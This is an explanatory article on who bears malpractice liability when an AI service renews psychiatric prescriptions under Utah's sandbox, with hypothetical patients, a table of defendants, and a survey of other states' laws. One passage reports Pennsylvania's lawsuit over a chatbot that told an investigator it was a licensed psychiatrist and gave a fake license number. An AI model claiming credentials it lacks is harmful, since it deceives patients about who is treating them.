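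In an ordinary malpractice case, the patient has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant failed to act as a reasonably careful professional would, that this failure caused an injury, and that the injury led to losses that money can compensate. The patient usually needs a medical expert to explain what a careful professional would have done.

Suppose Legion's AI never asks Tom about his sleep or spending and renews his escitalopram. His mania gets worse, he runs up large debts and he ends up in the hospital. Tom could consider four defendants:

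| Defendant | Tom's argument | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Legion | It designed, tested or supervised the AI carelessly | Courts have no settled standard of care for such an AI |
| The named physician | The physician approved a poor protocol or failed to supervise it | The physician never dealt with Tom and may deny owing him a duty |
| The pharmacist | The pharmacist should have questioned the renewal | The order matched his last prescription, and the pharmacist may not have seen his answers |
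| The original prescriber | The doctor mistook bipolar disorder for depression | The doctor had no part in the renewal |

Tom would most naturally sue Legion. He could argue that any careful clinician would have asked about his sleep and that Legion should have made its AI do the same. Legion's promises to the state could help him if they resemble Doctronic's proposal, which commits its AI to assess patients as a licensed physician would and to log every decision point. Tom's lawyers could then use the log to show which questions the AI left out.

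Tom might also argue that the AI was a defective product. Under strict product liability, a patient may not have to prove that the company was careless, only that a defect in its product caused the injury. Courts have traditionally applied that law to physical goods, and how far it applies to software is unsettled. Legislators in one state proposed treating chatbots as products for this purpose, but the bill died, according to Manatt Health.

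If Legion's contract follows Doctronic's, the Division of Professional Licensing would not discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber. A patient could still sue that physician for malpractice, because the division's promise doesn't bind patients or courts.

Tom's case against a physician would be much simpler if his request had been among the first 250. A physician who had read his record and approved the renewal would have made an individual decision that another psychiatrist could evaluate. Legion might then argue that the physician's mistake, not the AI's, caused the injury. One state bill described by Manatt Health would stop AI companies from avoiding liability on the grounds that a clinician failed to override the software.

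A pharmacist would be at greater risk of liability in a case like Maria's. Suppose the pharmacy had recently dispensed tramadol to her and then filled the AI's renewal of sertraline without checking the combination. Both drugs would be in the pharmacy's records, so her lawyers would not need to show that the pharmacist should have spotted a psychiatric symptom.

The doctor who first prescribed Tom's escitalopram could be liable for a careless diagnosis. That doctor would reply that the original prescription had run out and that Legion took on the job of checking whether Tom should continue. If Tom had gone a year without symptoms of mania, the first diagnosis might also have been reasonable at the time.

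Suing the state would be difficult because governments have broad immunity for regulatory decisions. Doctronic's contract also requires the company to protect the two state agencies from claims arising from its work under the agreement.

### Proving that the renewal caused the harm

The company is liable for a careless renewal only if the renewal caused the injury. Legion could argue that a busy doctor would also have renewed Tom's escitalopram, perhaps without asking him anything. Tom would have a good reply, because Legion's agreement requires the AI to refer patients with signs of mania to a clinician. If he would have answered a question about sleep truthfully, the AI should have referred him, and the clinician could have stopped the drug.

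Maria would have a weaker case if she became depressed again after a renewal. Patients can relapse even under good care, and she would have to show that the AI's mistake more likely than not caused her relapse. If 20 of every 100 similar patients relapsed when clinicians handled their renewals, and 25 of every 100 did when the AI handled them, the AI would account for only 5 of those 25 relapses, or 20%. Unless Maria had evidence about her own case, such as an alarming answer that the AI ignored, she would probably lose.

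So the service could cause extra harm across many patients without any one of them being able to prove it in court. Lawsuits can't replace the state's monitoring for that kind of harm.

Utah divides damages according to each party's share of the fault, including the patient's, and patients recover nothing if their share is half or more. Suppose Tom's losses are $300,000 and a jury assigns 50% of the fault to Legion, 20% to his original doctor and 30% to Tom for hiding symptoms. Legion would owe $150,000, the doctor would owe $60,000, and Tom would bear the remaining $90,000. If he had lied about his sleep to get past the AI on a second attempt, the jury might assign him 50% or more, in which case he would recover nothing.

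### Whether there would be money to pay

The office requires companies to carry malpractice insurance that explicitly covers risks from AI decisions, or to insure themselves, before they enroll a patient, according to its FAQ. An ordinary malpractice policy might cover only the acts of human professionals, so a patient who won a lawsuit could find that the defendant can't pay.

Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind AI malpractice policy, according to Marketplace. Legion hasn't announced which option it chose, and the FAQ gives no minimum amount of coverage. If Legion insures itself, it would pay claims from its own money. It has raised about $23 million and spent some of it, so one very large award could threaten the business. Patients would be safer if Legion had an outside insurer whose policy clearly covered the AI.

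The insurance rule may also have come after the first agreement. Doctronic's published contract from October 2025 has no clause on malpractice insurance or on liability disclaimers in the company's terms of use. The state's slides for the medical board list changes to those terms "to clarify liability" among later improvements to the pilot. Legion's signed agreement would show whether the company's duties are in the contract, where they are easiest to enforce.

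The ban on broad disclaimers still allows narrower terms, so a company might ask patients to accept private arbitration instead of going to court. The FAQ doesn't mention arbitration. If companies used it widely, courts would have fewer chances to answer the questions Mello raised.

Legislators have not answered these questions either. States introduced about 20 bills on liability for AI tools in the first part of 2026 and passed none, according to Manatt Health. In Congress, Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft that would require AI developers to take reasonable care and make them share liability for foreseeable harm with the companies using their systems. Pressure to settle the issue may grow if public insurance starts to pay for AI care. The federal agency that runs Medicare published a plan in November for covering clinical AI, and Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *DEA telemedicine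 rule settles prescribing flap*, noted that such payments could raise hard questions about who is liable for mistakes.

### How other states treat AI care

Legion wants to offer renewals nationwide, but Utah's agreement protects it only in Utah. Several states have instead restricted AI in mental health care. In August 2025, Illinois passed one of the first laws to explicitly prohibit AI in therapeutic decision-making, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026). Colorado and Maine followed in 2026 with laws that let licensed therapists use AI for support but bar it from making independent therapeutic decisions.

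These laws focus on talk therapy, so they may not cover renewing an antidepressant prescription. Legion would still have difficulty operating in Illinois, because the state's ordinary licensing laws also apply and the company has no waiver there.

Vermont's law could be a more direct obstacle. Since June 2026, it has barred companies from offering mental health services to the public, including through AI, unless a mental health professional provides them or they are part of an approved study. Professionals who use AI must review and approve the services. Legion's first stage might comply if a suitable clinician checked every renewal, but its later stages probably would not.

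Legislators in Idaho and Iowa have proposed going further than Utah by licensing AI providers. Their bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favors wider use of AI, and would first give companies a two-year provisional license. Iowa's bill would also create a board for "autonomous medical practice" with one physician and four members with expertise in areas such as AI or health technology. Neither legislature passed its bill before adjourning for the year.

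Such a license might help Legion more than Utah's waiver, because the company could argue that its AI is a practitioner "licensed by law" under the federal drug act. The FDA could still regulate the software as a device. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill from a group that drafts legislation for conservative state lawmakers, would also set up an advisory board for autonomous clinical practice.

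Regulators elsewhere are defending the idea that only a human can hold a medical license. Pennsylvania and its medical board sued Character Technologies in May 2026 after one of the company's chatbots told an investigator that it was a licensed psychiatrist and gave a fake license number. The state accuses the company itself of practicing medicine without a license, a claim that does not require an injured patient. No court had ruled on that claim by the summer. The case differs from Legion's because a user had created the chatbot, and the company says it tells users that its characters are fictional.

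Other states have restricted the professional titles and credentials an AI system may use or imply. Oregon bars any "nonhuman entity" from using a professional nursing title, according to Health Law Advisor's *Emilie Is Not a Psychiatrist*. Helms (2025) told one of California's licensing boards, in *Consideration of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Regulation and Disclosure Requirements*, that the state forbids companies to let an AI system imply that it holds a health care license. Legion could comply with rules like these by making clear that patients are dealing with software, but that would not authorize its AI to prescribe.

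A few states might offer Legion something closer to Utah's arrangement. The Associated Press named Texas and Wyoming among the states waiving rules for AI, but Manatt Health found no public report of any company using Texas's sandbox by the summer. In June, Doctronic was in talks to expand to Arizona and Wyoming. Connecticut has ordered a plan for its own sandbox, including a study of whether states could recognize one another's agreements, but it isn't due until January 2028.
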